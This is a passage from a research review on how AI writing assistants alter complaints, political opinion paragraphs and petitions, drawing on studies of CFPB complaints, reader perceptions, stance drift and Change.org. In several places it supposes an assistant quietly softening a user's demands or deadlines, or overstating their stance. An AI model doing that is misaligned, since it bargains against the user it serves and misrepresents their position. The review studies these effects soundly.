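The writers in these experiments had nothing to lose. Changing an answer about fracking didn't affect them, but a tenant who complains about a boiler and settles for less ends up with a colder flat or less money. The tenant also has more information about the boiler than the assistant, and has usually decided what to ask for before starting to type. The assistants in the opinion experiments had instructions to favour one side, whereas an ordinary assistant may only tend to be polite.

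Strong feelings may not fully protect writers from an assistant's influence, since people shifted even on the death penalty, about which many hold firm views. But a half-point shift on a five-point scale has no obvious equivalent in the pounds or days a letter might demand. A conciliatory assistant would lower the demand itself only if it suggested asking for less, not just asking more nicely, and the writer either let the smaller request into the letter or came to think it was enough.

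Assistants seem most likely to change what writers ask for when part of the demand is still undecided. A tenant may be sure about wanting the boiler repaired but have no figure in mind for compensation. Suppose the tenant has spent £90 on electric heaters and types "I would also like". If the assistant suggests "you to consider a gesture of goodwill", the tenant may accept it and never work out the £90. The tenant then asks for less than they could have, without giving up any demand they had already settled on.

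The effect would change the tenant's mind as well as the letter only if it lasted. The surveys came soon after the writing, but a dispute about repairs can run for weeks. The tenant is also reminded of the grievance every cold morning, unlike someone complaining about a single overcharge.

Assistants could also strengthen demands. Jakesch and colleagues influenced people in both directions with the same model by changing only its instructions. An assistant that suggested "the £90 I have spent on heaters, with receipts enclosed" might lead a writer to ask for more. The experiments therefore support concern about an assistant's bias in either direction, but they do not establish that assistants favour smaller demands.

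No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a conciliatory assistant lowers what a complainant asks for. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) comes closest. In its role-play, a customer who believes he received the wrong basketball jersey wants a refund, the seller refuses, and each has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o played the customer and 164 people played the seller. Some pairs had an AI mediator built on GPT-5 models, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had no mediator.

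After the AI mediator's messages, the sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human mediators produced no reliable fall. But calming people down did not clearly help settle disputes. Someone walked away from 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one, and differences of that size could easily be chance.

The AI mediator also proposed trade-offs, at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for human mediators. In one case it suggested that the customer either get a full refund but pay for return postage, or keep the jersey and take a partial refund. Either might be a sensible compromise, but an assistant that quietly added such an offer to the customer's own letter would be bargaining against its user. The experiment cannot show whether a person would have accepted the partial refund, because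 the complainant was a model with fixed priorities. The mediator also had instructions to be neutral, which a complainant's assistant should not be.

A direct test would need human complainants and a record of what they demanded before using an assistant. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) used a suitable design for a different subject. Pairs of people who disagreed about gun policy chatted online, and in some pairs one person received suggested rephrasings, which they could send, edit or ignore. Participants answered the same questions about gun regulation before and after the chat. For complainants, the equivalent question would be how much money they would accept, or what repair and by what date.

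## How readers see people who write with AI

The person handling a complaint usually sees only the finished letter, and has to guess from it how angry the complainant is and how likely they are to give up. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested how AI changes guesses like these in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*. They ran five studies with short paragraphs about British politics, and preregistered each one by putting their plans on record before collecting the data.

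### Two paragraphs by the same writer

In the first study, 1,501 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, each gave their views on three political propositions. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and expanded these notes into a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph based on only the rating, only the notes or only the finished paragraph. Participants edited the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and chose whether they would rather use that version or their own to explain their view to someone.

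Another 10,017 people read ten paragraphs each and rated them on 29 measures, covering the opinion, the quality of the writing, and the writer's personality, emotions and background. Nobody told them who had written the paragraphs or that AI might be involved. The main comparison left out the 16% of cases where the writer preferred their own version, because they would probably not have sent the other one. Both paragraphs in a pair came from the same person, so differences between people who like using AI and people who don't cannot explain the results.

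Writers seemed more confident (+7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme in their opinions (+4.5) when they used AI, but less angry (−3.7) and less disgusted (−3.5). An earlier version of the paper, which had only three of the five studies, reports slightly smaller changes (7.4, 4.3, 3.2 and 3.1, respectively). Some other impressions changed more. The AI-assisted paragraphs seemed about 23 points more informative and 9 points clearer, and their writers seemed friendlier, more optimistic, better educated and richer.

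Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers reported about themselves, and found that AI assistance made those impressions less accurate. The clearer prose was therefore not simply showing readers what the writers really thought.

Writers also became harder to tell apart. On 22 of the 29 measures, including confidence, ratings varied less for AI-assisted paragraphs than for the writers' own. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found a similar narrowing in texts themselves. When models polished writing from seven collections, they kept the main content but reduced the variation in its complexity by 21–50%. If a landlord's tenants all write through an assistant, the landlord might therefore struggle to tell which one is about to call the council.

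### Less angry and more certain

Anger and certainty normally go together, but they did not in the AI-assisted paragraphs. According to the research reviewed in *From outrage to action*, people get angry when they feel sure who caused a harm and believe it was intentional, and the anger then makes them feel more certain and more in control.

An AI assistant could make a complaint both less angry and more certain. In an invented example, a tenant writes, "I'm sick of this. I think you were meant to fix the boiler weeks ago." The assistant rewrites this as, "You have failed to repair the boiler within a reasonable time." Removing "I'm sick of this" makes the complaint less angry, and removing "I think" makes it more certain.

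A single score for softness would hide these opposing changes. Averaging the changes that Röttger and colleagues found in confidence, extremity, anger and disgust, as four signs of force, would give a rise of 1.3 points. That looks like almost no effect, although each rating moved by at least 3.5 points. A researcher would find softening by measuring only anger and the opposite by measuring only confidence.

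Sounding less angry and more confident may not hurt a complainant much, since confidence helped to explain why threats worked better than anger in Sinaceur and colleagues' negotiations. But a tenant can sound quite sure that the landlord is at fault without demanding a repair by Friday, and the readers in these studies did not rate demands or deadlines.

### Notes leave more for the model to add

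The ratings changed most when the model received the least information. Across the 20 ratings on a 100-point scale, the average change in either direction was about 10 points when the model received only the agreement rating or the notes, about 6 when it received the full paragraph with an instruction to improve it, and between 4 and 5 when the instruction was to rewrite it.

One likely reason is that people seldom write in their notes how sure they are. A tenant who types "boiler, 23 days, two promises" gives three facts but no tone, so the model has to supply one. A finished draft contains the tenant's own mixture of anger and doubt, and the model can keep some of it. Complainants who want to sound like themselves will therefore probably do better if they write the letter first. However, the average does not show how much anger remains after rewriting, because it combines emotions with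 ratings such as clarity.

### Why other essays became more neutral

Abdulhai and colleagues found more neutral essays among heavy users of a model, which seems to conflict with the finding that people who write with AI look more extreme to readers. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

One difference between the studies is the task. A proposition about government policy calls for agreement or disagreement, while the question about money and happiness leaves more room for a middle answer. The input also differed, because the model in the political study always received the writer's position in some form. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay about money can leave out their own view, and the model may then discuss both sides.

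The studies also used different measures. Abdulhai and colleagues sorted opinions into for, against and neutral, which would not capture a shift from mild to fervent support. Röttger and colleagues had people rate the strength of each opinion, so the average could rise even if a few paragraphs became neutral. Röttger and colleagues also compared each writer with themselves, whereas the heavy users were a self-selected group.

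In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a position to argue on each of 112 debate topics, on a five-step scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A fresh copy of the same model then read the argument and rated its position on the same scale. When GPT-5.4 had to argue a moderate position, the copy rated the result as strong on the same side about 82% of the time. Strong positions became moderate less than 1% of the time, and hardly any became neutral. All nine models strengthened positions more often than they moderated them. A model told which side to argue therefore seems more likely to overstate the case than to soften it.

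Some of that exaggeration came from the model that read the arguments. Liu and colleagues had nine people label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether to abandon the use of AI. When GPT-5.4 had been told to disagree moderately, most readers did not see strong disagreement in the arguments, but GPT-5.4 consistently did. A landlord who asks a model to summarise a tenant's mild complaint might likewise get a harsher version. More seriously, when GPT-5.4 was told to agree, though not strongly, that people should abandon AI, most readers took each of the 20 arguments it wrote as disagreement.

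Models can also lean towards one side of an issue. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn people's arguments into social media posts and to improve existing posts, while preserving the original voice and meaning. On most topics, the results still drifted in a consistent direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. They measured this with classifiers that scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

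A lean like this affects the two sides differently. If a supporter's post moves from 0.8 to 0.9 and an opponent's from 0.2 to 0.3, the supporter looks more extreme and the opponent milder, while the average strength of opinion stays the same. A study of gun control and atheism cannot show whether complaints have an equivalent lean, towards tenants or landlords.

### Writers accept the changes

Röttger and colleagues asked writers to keep editing the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were small. The writers preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. Convenience is an unlikely reason for the preference, because they had already written a paragraph themselves.

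Yet the same writers objected to some of these changes when asked about them in general. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average acceptance was 81 for AI making their writing seem clearer, but 35 for AI making their political views seem more extreme. They also generally disliked the idea of AI changing the emotions readers saw in their writing.

Perhaps they had not realised that this could happen. To find out, Röttger and colleagues repeated the writing task with 669 new people in a second study. Some of them had to click through a warning before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Depending on the group, the warning mentioned changes that earlier writers had welcomed (such as clearer writing), changes they had disliked (such as seeming more extreme), or both.

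The warnings made no reliable difference to how often people edited the text or preferred it. Each warning went to fewer than 200 writers, so a small effect could have gone undetected, but the result is consistent with Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, in which warnings also failed.

### Choosing among several drafts

If writers don't correct the text, the assistant might have to. In a third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, Röttger and colleagues tried to stop the models from making writers seem more extreme. All the AI paragraphs in this study were generated from notes, where the problem had been worst. Without any correction, these paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

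The simplest remedy was a longer prompt, with a warning that AI assistance tends to make writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and an instruction not to distort the writer's position. The effect shrank only to 6.2 points, a reduction small enough to be chance.

Liu and colleagues had a similar experience with GPT-5.4, which did a little better when asked to check its work against the intended position. When they worded the check as an impartial reviewer's and had the model reason more before answering, the share of moderate positions that it turned into strong ones fell from about 82% to about 30%. The extra reasoning made the model worse at staying neutral when asked to, but that would matter to few people writing complaints.

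Röttger and colleagues had more success with *reranking*, in which the model writes several versions and a separate program picks one. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained a scoring model on the readers' ratings from the first study. Given a paragraph, it predicts where readers will place the writer's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as the midpoint.
2. They trained another scoring model to make the same prediction from a writer's notes. It estimates how readers would have placed the paragraph that the writer would have produced alone, which an assistant normally never sees.
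3. The AI assistant wrote two sets of five candidate paragraphs from the notes.
4. For each candidate, the program worked out how far the predicted opinion lay from 50, and compared this with the predicted distance for the writer's own paragraph.
5. It multiplied the gap by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme than the writer and by 0.448 if it was milder. These weights are the shares of writers in the first study who had objected to each kind of change.
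6. The writer received the candidate with the lowest result.

In this invented case, the notes suggest that readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70, which is 20 points from the midpoint.

| Candidate | Predicted opinion | Distance from 50 | Compared with the writer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 32 | 12 points more extreme | 8.3 |
| B | 58 | 8 | 12 points milder | 5.4 |
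| C | 73 | 23 | 3 points more extreme | 2.1 |

The program would choose C. If only A and B were available, it would choose B, even though both are equally far from what the writer meant, because the method ranks text that is too mild above text that is too strong. A complainant might want those weights reversed.

The formula can also miss a reversed argument. A candidate at 30 argues for the opposite side, but its penalty would be zero because it is 20 points from the midpoint, as the writer is. A model working from the writer's own reasons should rarely reverse the argument, but GPT-5.4 reversed 20 arguments about abandoning AI, so it can happen.

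Reranking cut the polarising effect by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. The scoring models were typically off by 6 to 9 points on any one text, so they could not guarantee a faithful result for a particular writer. Writers also liked the chosen paragraphs less, preferring the AI's version to their own in 49% of cases, compared with 59% without reranking.

The likely reason is that reranking also reduced the benefits people wanted, shrinking the gains in confidence and clarity by about 27% each. Readers who found a writer extreme also tended to find that writer confident and clear, so selecting for one quality affected the others. Developers who want satisfied users therefore have little incentive to adopt the method.

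Nobody appears to have tried it, but a program could in principle protect a complaint by reranking drafts and choosing the one that best keeps the tenant's demand and deadline. This might require less of a trade-off, since adding "by Friday" to a clear sentence does not make it less clear.

### Trust, persuasion and a reader who has to pay

The last two studies tested whether these impressions affect what readers do or believe. They used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the first study. In each pair, the AI had worked from notes and the writer had not preferred their own version. The pairs were split evenly between those in which AI had changed readers' ratings the most and those in which it had changed them the least.

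In the fourth study, 802 readers played a trust game. Each reader received 20p for each of four paragraphs and could give any part of it to the paragraph's writer. Readers believed that the gift would triple and that the writer could then return some of the money, but the researchers had fixed the returns in advance. Readers gave more to writers whose paragraphs were AI-assisted. In the fifth study, 7,996 readers stated their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it, and the AI-assisted paragraphs persuaded them more. Both effects were largest for the pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most.

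In this study, writers did not lose trust or influence when their text became less angry. But the same paragraphs also became clearer, more informative and more confident, so the result doesn't show that removing the anger helped. The researchers also didn't randomly assign how much the AI changed each paragraph. It may have changed vague or clumsy paragraphs more than good ones, and any competent edit improves a clumsy paragraph more. If so, people who find writing difficult would benefit most from using an assistant for their complaints.

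These readers did not know that AI was involved, and knowing might have reversed the gain in trust. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), 261 people in Japan rated the author of a text, then rated the author again after learning that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of it. They generally found the author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable the second time, especially in personal writing such as a letter of thanks. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

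AI had written all the texts, and the wording stayed the same between the two ratings, so only the readers' beliefs had changed. Being asked the same question again after hearing about the AI may have encouraged readers to lower their scores. Still, the result suggests that a complaint handler who suspects a chatbot wrote a letter could doubt the complainant's sincerity, even if the letter is accurate. Nakano and colleagues included a letter of apology but no complaint.

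A complaint handler also has more at stake than the readers in either experiment. Trusting a writer in the game risked 20p, whereas accepting a tenant's complaint may mean paying for a new boiler. If a model reads the complaint first, it may respond to different qualities, such as the tact that stronger models favoured in Nguyen and colleagues' game.

The writers also had little to lose. Nothing happened to them if a paragraph made them seem more extreme than they were. Someone who has spent 23 days without heating may read the assistant's version more carefully and put back what it left out. All the writers and readers were in the UK, and the assistants were models available in mid-2025. Later models could change impressions differently, although Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT never produced reliable changes in opposite directions, and GPT-5.4 also overstated moderate positions.

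Most importantly, the paragraphs were opinions on public policy, not complaints. Their readers were strangers who were not responsible for the policy, so an assistant had no accusation against them to tone down and no deadline to remove.

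## Complaints to US financial firms, before and after ChatGPT

Unlike the people who rated political paragraphs, a bank that receives a complaint has a claim to settle. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency, publishes how firms respond to such complaints. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 of these complaints, sent between March 2015 and March 2024. They also ran experiments on how people respond to complaints edited by ChatGPT. Their work is the most direct evidence on whether AI assistance changes a complaint's practical effect.

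### What counts as relief

A consumer who complains to the CFPB names the company and the type of problem, and describes what happened. The CFPB forwards the complaint to the company, which normally has 15 days to answer and at most 60. The company reports whether it gave monetary relief (such as a refund), non-monetary relief (such as correcting a credit report or stopping a debt collector's calls) or only an explanation. Shin and colleagues counted either kind of relief as a success.

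According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), companies closed 37% of complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief and fewer than 1% with monetary relief. Monetary relief was more common for complaints about credit cards (12%) and bank accounts (10%), but 88% of all complaints concerned credit reporting, where it was very rare. A higher relief rate may therefore mean more corrected records but few extra refunds.

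Shin and colleagues could read only the complaints whose writers had agreed to publish them. They also excluded complaints under 500 characters, which were too short for the AI-writing detector, so their data would not include an angry two-line demand for a $35 refund.

### Finding the AI-assisted complaints

The detector scored each complaint from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that AI had helped write it. Shin and colleagues labelled complaints "Likely-AI" at 99 or above and "Likely-Human" at 5 or below, and left out the rest when they compared outcomes. They chose 99 because lower thresholds wrongly flagged more complaints from before ChatGPT existed.

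Almost no complaints reached an AI-detection score of 99 before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, but 9.8% did by March 2024. After the release, firms gave relief to 49.3% of complaints classed as Likely-AI and 39.9% of those classed as Likely-Human.

The high threshold keeps false alarms rare but misses a lot of AI writing. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, identifies the program as Winston AI and reports a test of it on 100 complaints that were written before ChatGPT's release and then edited by ChatGPT. Half of the edited versions scored above 99.69, but a quarter scored below 95.65, so between a quarter and a half would have fallen below the threshold.

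Most of those would have fallen into the middle group, so they would not have contaminated the human group. But the complaints left in the AI group are probably those that AI wrote or heavily reworked, so the results may not apply to somebody who asked only for spelling corrections, or who restored their own deadline after the AI removed it.

A second detector agreed with Winston AI on 94.1% of complaints from April 2022 to March 2023. But people wrote most of those complaints without AI, so the detectors could agree this often and still differ on many of the AI-assisted ones. The second detector also flagged about 3% of complaints written before ChatGPT came out.

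### Allowing for who uses AI

AI did not necessarily cause the raw gap of 9.4 percentage points in relief, because people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 may have had stronger cases or different problems. Roughly half of the gap disappeared when Shin and colleagues compared complaints from the same month and zip code about the same type of issue.

Such comparisons can adjust only for differences that are in the data. To account for other differences, Shin and colleagues used *instrumental variables*. An instrument is something that makes people more or less likely to use AI but has no other effect on whether they get relief, so if relief rises and falls with the instrument, AI must be the reason.

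Suppose two towns are alike except that one has better Internet access. In that town, 12% of complainants use AI and 40.7% of all complaints win relief. In the other, 2% use AI and 40.0% win relief. AI use is 10 percentage points higher in the first town and the relief rate is 0.7 points higher, so using AI must raise a complaint's chances by 7 points (0.7 ÷ 0.10). The calculation compares whole towns, so it doesn't matter if people who use AI differ from those who don't. But if better Internet access helped complainants in some other way, the 7-point estimate would wrongly include that effect.

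Shin and colleagues used two instruments, both measured by zip code in a 2017–2021 census survey. One was the share of households with Internet access, which makes ChatGPT easier to use. The other was the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, which may make ChatGPT more useful. This second share only roughly measures language difficulties, since many bilingual people write excellent English. Both instruments predicted AI use, and AI-assisted complaints increased first in the areas with the most speakers of other languages.

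The method has two steps. The first equation uses the instruments and the other recorded information to predict how likely each complaint is to be Likely-AI. The difference between the prediction and the actual result, called the *residual*, stands for the unrecorded reasons why someone used AI. The second equation uses AI use, the residual and the other recorded information to predict relief, so that the residual absorbs the influence of those unrecorded reasons.

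By this method, using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). The residual had a negative effect, which Shin and colleagues take to mean that the people most inclined to use AI, for reasons not in the data, would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. They call this *negative selection* and describe AI as an equaliser because it seems to help people who would have done badly without it.

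### How far to trust the estimate

If the instruments affected relief by some other route, they should also have predicted relief before ChatGPT existed. Shin and colleagues tested this on 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022 and found no reliable link between either instrument and relief. Internet access on its own failed this test in the paper's 2025 version but passed in the published version, which also accounts for each complaint's text.

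Passing the test is weak evidence, because the test could have missed a direct effect large enough to matter. By the study's figures, the language measure would affect relief through AI by less than 0.01 on the model's scale, even if a tenth of complaints were AI-assisted. The test could not rule out a direct effect of 0.06, several times as large.

Such an effect could plausibly arise in two ways. *Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (2021) reports that complaints from low-income zip codes with large African American populations were about 30% less likely to win financial restitution than those from high-income zip codes with small African American populations. Shin and colleagues adjusted for local income and education but not for race. Internet access could also help people attach evidence. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), based on nearly two million complaints,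 finds that firms respond better to consumers who send documents, allege fraud and explicitly ask for a refund.

The estimated size of the effect also depends heavily on the statistical model. The table gives the main estimates as multiples of the odds of relief (the chance of getting relief divided by the chance of not getting it).

| How Shin and colleagues compared the complaints | Odds of relief with AI, relative to without |
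|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.5 times |
| Same month, zip code and issue, without instruments | 1.2 times |
| Instruments, published version | 1.4 times |
| Instruments, 2025 version | 1.6 times |
| Instruments, 2025 version, within the 200 largest companies | 1.2 times |
| Instruments, 2025 version, two other formulas for the residual | 3.7 and 7.3 times |

Every estimate favours AI, so the direction of the effect looks more certain than its size. The interval of 4.9 to 8.9 points is surprisingly narrow, given that the instruments explain only a tiny part of the variation in who used AI. An estimate based on them alone would probably be uncertain by tens of points. Much of the apparent precision must come from the assumed form of the equations, which would also explain why changing the residual formula matters so much. The finding about negative selection depends on the same assumptions.

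The smaller effect within companies suggests that part of the advantage came from which firms people complained about. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) found that in 176,942 complaints about bank accounts, the company predicted the response better than any other recorded category. Bank of America usually gave monetary relief in 30–50% of cases, and Capital One in fewer than 15%. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* finds little evidence that differences between firms drive restitution, so how much the company matters is still disputed.

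Shin and colleagues also found that, after ChatGPT's release, relief rates rose by 5.7 percentage points more in zip codes with at least one Likely-AI complaint than in those with none. That difference is too large for AI alone to explain, so something else probably changed in those areas. If a tenth of an area's complaints used AI, each would have to be 57 points more likely to succeed to raise the area's overall rate by 5.7 points.

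### The same complaints, edited by ChatGPT

Experiments avoid most of these problems because the researchers decide which complaints AI edits. In the first of three pilot studies by Shin and colleagues, 216 people read real complaints from before 2022 and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer monetary compensation. Complaints that had won money from firms averaged slightly higher (4.75) than those that had not (4.20).

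In the second pilot, 212 people said what they would want ChatGPT to change if they had written such a complaint and wanted money. They rated ten possible requests from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Request to ChatGPT | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Clearer | 3.78 |
| More coherent | 3.71 |
| More professional | 3.71 |
| More concise | 3.62 |
| More persuasive | 3.54 |
| More fact-based | 3.21 |
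| More assertive | 3.05 |
| More polite | 2.86 |
| Less repetitive | 2.82 |
| Less emotional | 2.82 |

On average, people leaned slightly against asking for more politeness or less emotion. If an assistant makes their complaints calmer anyway, many of them will get a change they did not ask for.

For the main experiments, Shin and colleagues chose 20 short complaints and had ChatGPT edit each one separately for clarity, coherence and professionalism. In the third pilot, 490 people rated the results, and the three edits were much alike. Asking for clarity raised the clarity rating by about 1.1 points out of 7 and the professionalism rating by about 1.7. A complainant who asks only for clarity may therefore also get a more professional tone and any softening that comes with it.

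In the three main experiments, 1,010 people imagined handling complaints and rated how likely they would be to offer monetary compensation. They did not know which complaints ChatGPT had edited.

| Experiment | Readers | Complaints | Increase on the 7-point scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 people recruited online | 20 originals and 60 edited versions | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 2 | 303 graduates with experience of working in finance | The same 80 | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
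| 3 | 406 people with experience of working in finance | 50 originals and 50 versions edited for clarity, similar in length | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

In the first experiment, the professional edits raised ratings by 0.38, the coherent ones by 0.28 and the clear ones by 0.26. The differences are too small to rank the edits, but there is no sign that a more professional tone hurt the complainant's case.

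The edited complaints in the first two experiments were longer than the originals, which may explain part of their advantage. The third experiment removed that difference, and the effect of editing for clarity fell from 0.26 to 0.17. It also used different complaints, so length may not fully explain the drop.

The 0.31 increase is modest, but it is more than half the difference between complaints that had won money from firms and those that had not. The effect can be larger when readers are thinking about style. In an experiment from the 2025 version, people rated each complaint's clarity or professionalism just before deciding on compensation, and editing raised the compensation rating by 1.01.

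Shin and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helped by improving the presentation without changing the facts. Models don't always preserve the facts, however. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite CFPB complaints with instructions to preserve every fact. Two other models then compared samples of the rewrites with the originals. One found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, and the other in 11.7%. Such errors could help or harm a complainant, so they don't by themselves explain the higher ratings.

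The larger limitation is that the readers weren't deciding how to spend real money, and they had no account records to check or company policy to follow. A real clerk who can look up whether the bank charged a fee twice may care less about how well the customer explains it.

### What a gain in clarity could hide

In both the field data and the experiments, complaints edited with AI did better than those that were not. These results count against the view that AI editing weakens individual claims for redress on balance. Any softening from the edits did not outweigh their benefits.

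But Shin and colleagues did not measure anger, blame or the strength of demands, so they cannot say how much softer the complaints became, or whether they became softer at all. Suppose a customer writes:

> You people took $35 off me for an overdraft I never had!! I'd put $200 in the day before, I've got the receipt. This is theft. I want it back by Friday or I'm closing my account.

An assistant might turn this into:

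> On 3 May, your bank charged me a $35 overdraft fee in error. I had deposited $200 on 2 May and have the receipt. I would appreciate a review of this charge.

The new version puts the events in order and makes the bank's mistake easy to see. It also asks for a "review" instead of a refund and drops the deadline, the threat to leave and the accusation of theft. If it succeeds more often than the original, the clearer facts may be the only reason. It might succeed even more often if it ended with "Please refund it by Friday, or I will close my account."

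The estimate of 6.9 points fits several accounts of what happened. The figures in this table are invented, apart from the total.

| Effect of clearer presentation | Effect of softer wording | Total |
|---|---|---|
| +6.9 | 0 | +6.9 |
| +9.9 | −3.0 | +6.9 |
| +3.9 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

In the second row, softening does harm that doesn't show in the total. In the third, it helps, as it might with the readers in Glikson and colleagues' experiments who paid angrier customers less. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a version of each complaint that was as polished as the edited one but as fierce as the original. Shin and colleagues did not include such a version.

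The balance could also differ between writers. An assistant can make a muddled complaint much clearer, but someone who already writes clearly has little to gain and just as much force to lose, so it could harm that person even if it helps most people. The negative selection that Shin and colleagues report would make this harm harder to see, because it suggests that people who needed the help were more likely to use it.

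AI might also have made some of the real complaints stronger, for example by adding a request for a refund or a reference to the law. Shin and colleagues tried to control for content by including an embedding of each text in their equations, but an embedding can easily fail to capture one added sentence. Explicit requests for refunds make firms more responsive, so firmer demands could explain part of the advantage in the field data, though not in experiments where the demand stayed the same.

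The CFPB's procedure also supplies some of the force that an assistant might remove. The consumer has to name the company, so even a vague sentence about "an error" is tied to the company responsible. The company has a deadline whether or not the consumer sets one, and it knows that a federal agency will receive its answer. The tenant's letter about the boiler isn't part of any such procedure, so if an assistant deletes "by Friday" and the warning about the council, the landlord is given no deadline and no notice that the council may get involved.

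### Since 2024

The field data cover only the first 16 months after ChatGPT's release. Later models may be better at preserving a writer's demands, and firms have had time to change. Shin and colleagues think it unlikely that firms were systematically checking for AI in that period, but warn that handlers might come to discount complaints that look AI-written. Participants in Nakano and colleagues' study did trust authors less after learning that AI had been involved.

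The advantage may also shrink as more people use AI, because a well-organised complaint stands out when most others are muddled. Participants in the first two experiments saw a similar contrast, since each read both original and edited complaints. If handlers judge complaints against one another, editing all of them would not raise everyone's chances by 6.9 points.

No independent team appears to have replicated the study. Wang, Zhu and Chen describe similar findings by "Sang and Bae", but the reference they give is to Shin, Kim and Shin.

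Priest's study is the nearest follow-up, although it tested AI systems as complaint handlers. Models rewrote 1,000 CFPB complaints in 36 styles that differed in the writer's apparent age, education, social class and type of area. Three AI systems then decided whether each version deserved money, another remedy or nothing. The share of complaints awarded money differed by no more than half a percentage point between any two groups, such as writers who sounded college-educated and those who did not. Changing the facts, for example by adding a documented bank error, had at least 49 times as much effect as the largest difference between groups.

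Wording still mattered in individual cases. When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, the decision on whether to award money differed between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. These differences went in both directions, so they mostly canceled out in the group averages. Models wrote all the versions, so the study did not compare polished complaints with the muddled originals.

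Priest also had a model rewrite every version of 500 of the complaints in a plain, polite style, with instructions to preserve the strength of each claim and request. The rewrites were more formal and less emotional, and the AI handlers responded to the facts about as strongly as before. The analysis was about fairness between groups, so it does not show whether the calmer versions won money more often. Priest warns that such rewriting can remove signs of distress, which some regulators expect firms to notice, and recommends keeping the customer's own words for any human reviewer.

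## Petitions on Change.org, before and after an AI writing tool

A bank must answer a complaint that the CFPB forwards, but a petition's organiser has to persuade strangers to sign before a council or company has much reason to respond. The nearest field evidence on AI and protest writing comes from Change.org, a website where anyone can post a petition and collect signatures. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used 1.5 million petitions posted there between 2022 and 2024 to study what happened when the site added an AI writing tool.

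### A tool that reached Australia late

The tool runs on a model from OpenAI and drafts a whole petition from a short description of the cause. Change.org began testing it with some users in April 2023, then launched it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October and in Australia in late December. The company delayed the Australian launch for internal reasons, not to run an experiment, but the delay gave the researchers eleven weeks in which similar people had different access to the tool.

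Comparing petitions from before and after the tool's launch would be misleading, because people everywhere were also starting to use ChatGPT. *Difference-in-differences* deals with this by taking the change in the group that got the tool and subtracting the change in a group that did not.

| | Typical length before | Typical length after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with the tool | 110 words | 180 words | +70 |
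| Australia | 100 words | 120 words | +20 |
| Estimated effect of the tool | | | +50 |

Australian petitions grew by 20 words without the tool, so the researcher assumes that the others would also have grown by 20 without it and attributes only the remaining 50 to the tool. This comparison works even though Australian petitions were shorter to begin with, as long as the two groups were following the same trend. Corpus and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups' trends in the 65 weeks before testing began.

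The estimates measure the effect of access to the tool, whether or not people used it. In the last of the eleven weeks, a detector classified 67.9% of petitions in the three countries as AI-written, but also 27.7% of those in Australia. Some of the Australian petitions were probably misclassified, and others may have been written with ChatGPT. The effect on petitions written with AI is therefore probably larger than the published estimates, whether positive or negative.

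### Longer, more alike and no more popular

| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +53.63 words (49%) |
| Median reading level | US school grade 8 | +1.49 grades |
| Average similarity between petitions (maximum 1) | 0.240 | +0.056 (23%) |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.51 percentage points |
| Share with at least ten signatures | 39% | −5.33 percentage points |

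The petitions became longer, harder to read and more like one another, but they did not attract more support. Only people who have signed can comment, so a comment is a sign of strong support. The estimated change in comments has a 95% interval of −6.36 to 1.34, which is compatible with a moderate fall or a small rise.

The fall in signatures looks more serious, but whether it is statistically reliable depends on the calculation. It is reliable if the researchers allow for events that affect all petitions in the same month. If they instead allow for events that affect all petitions in the same country, the interval runs from −11.6 to 0.95, which includes zero. The second calculation doesn't work well with only four countries, but the first can't allow for something specific to Australia.

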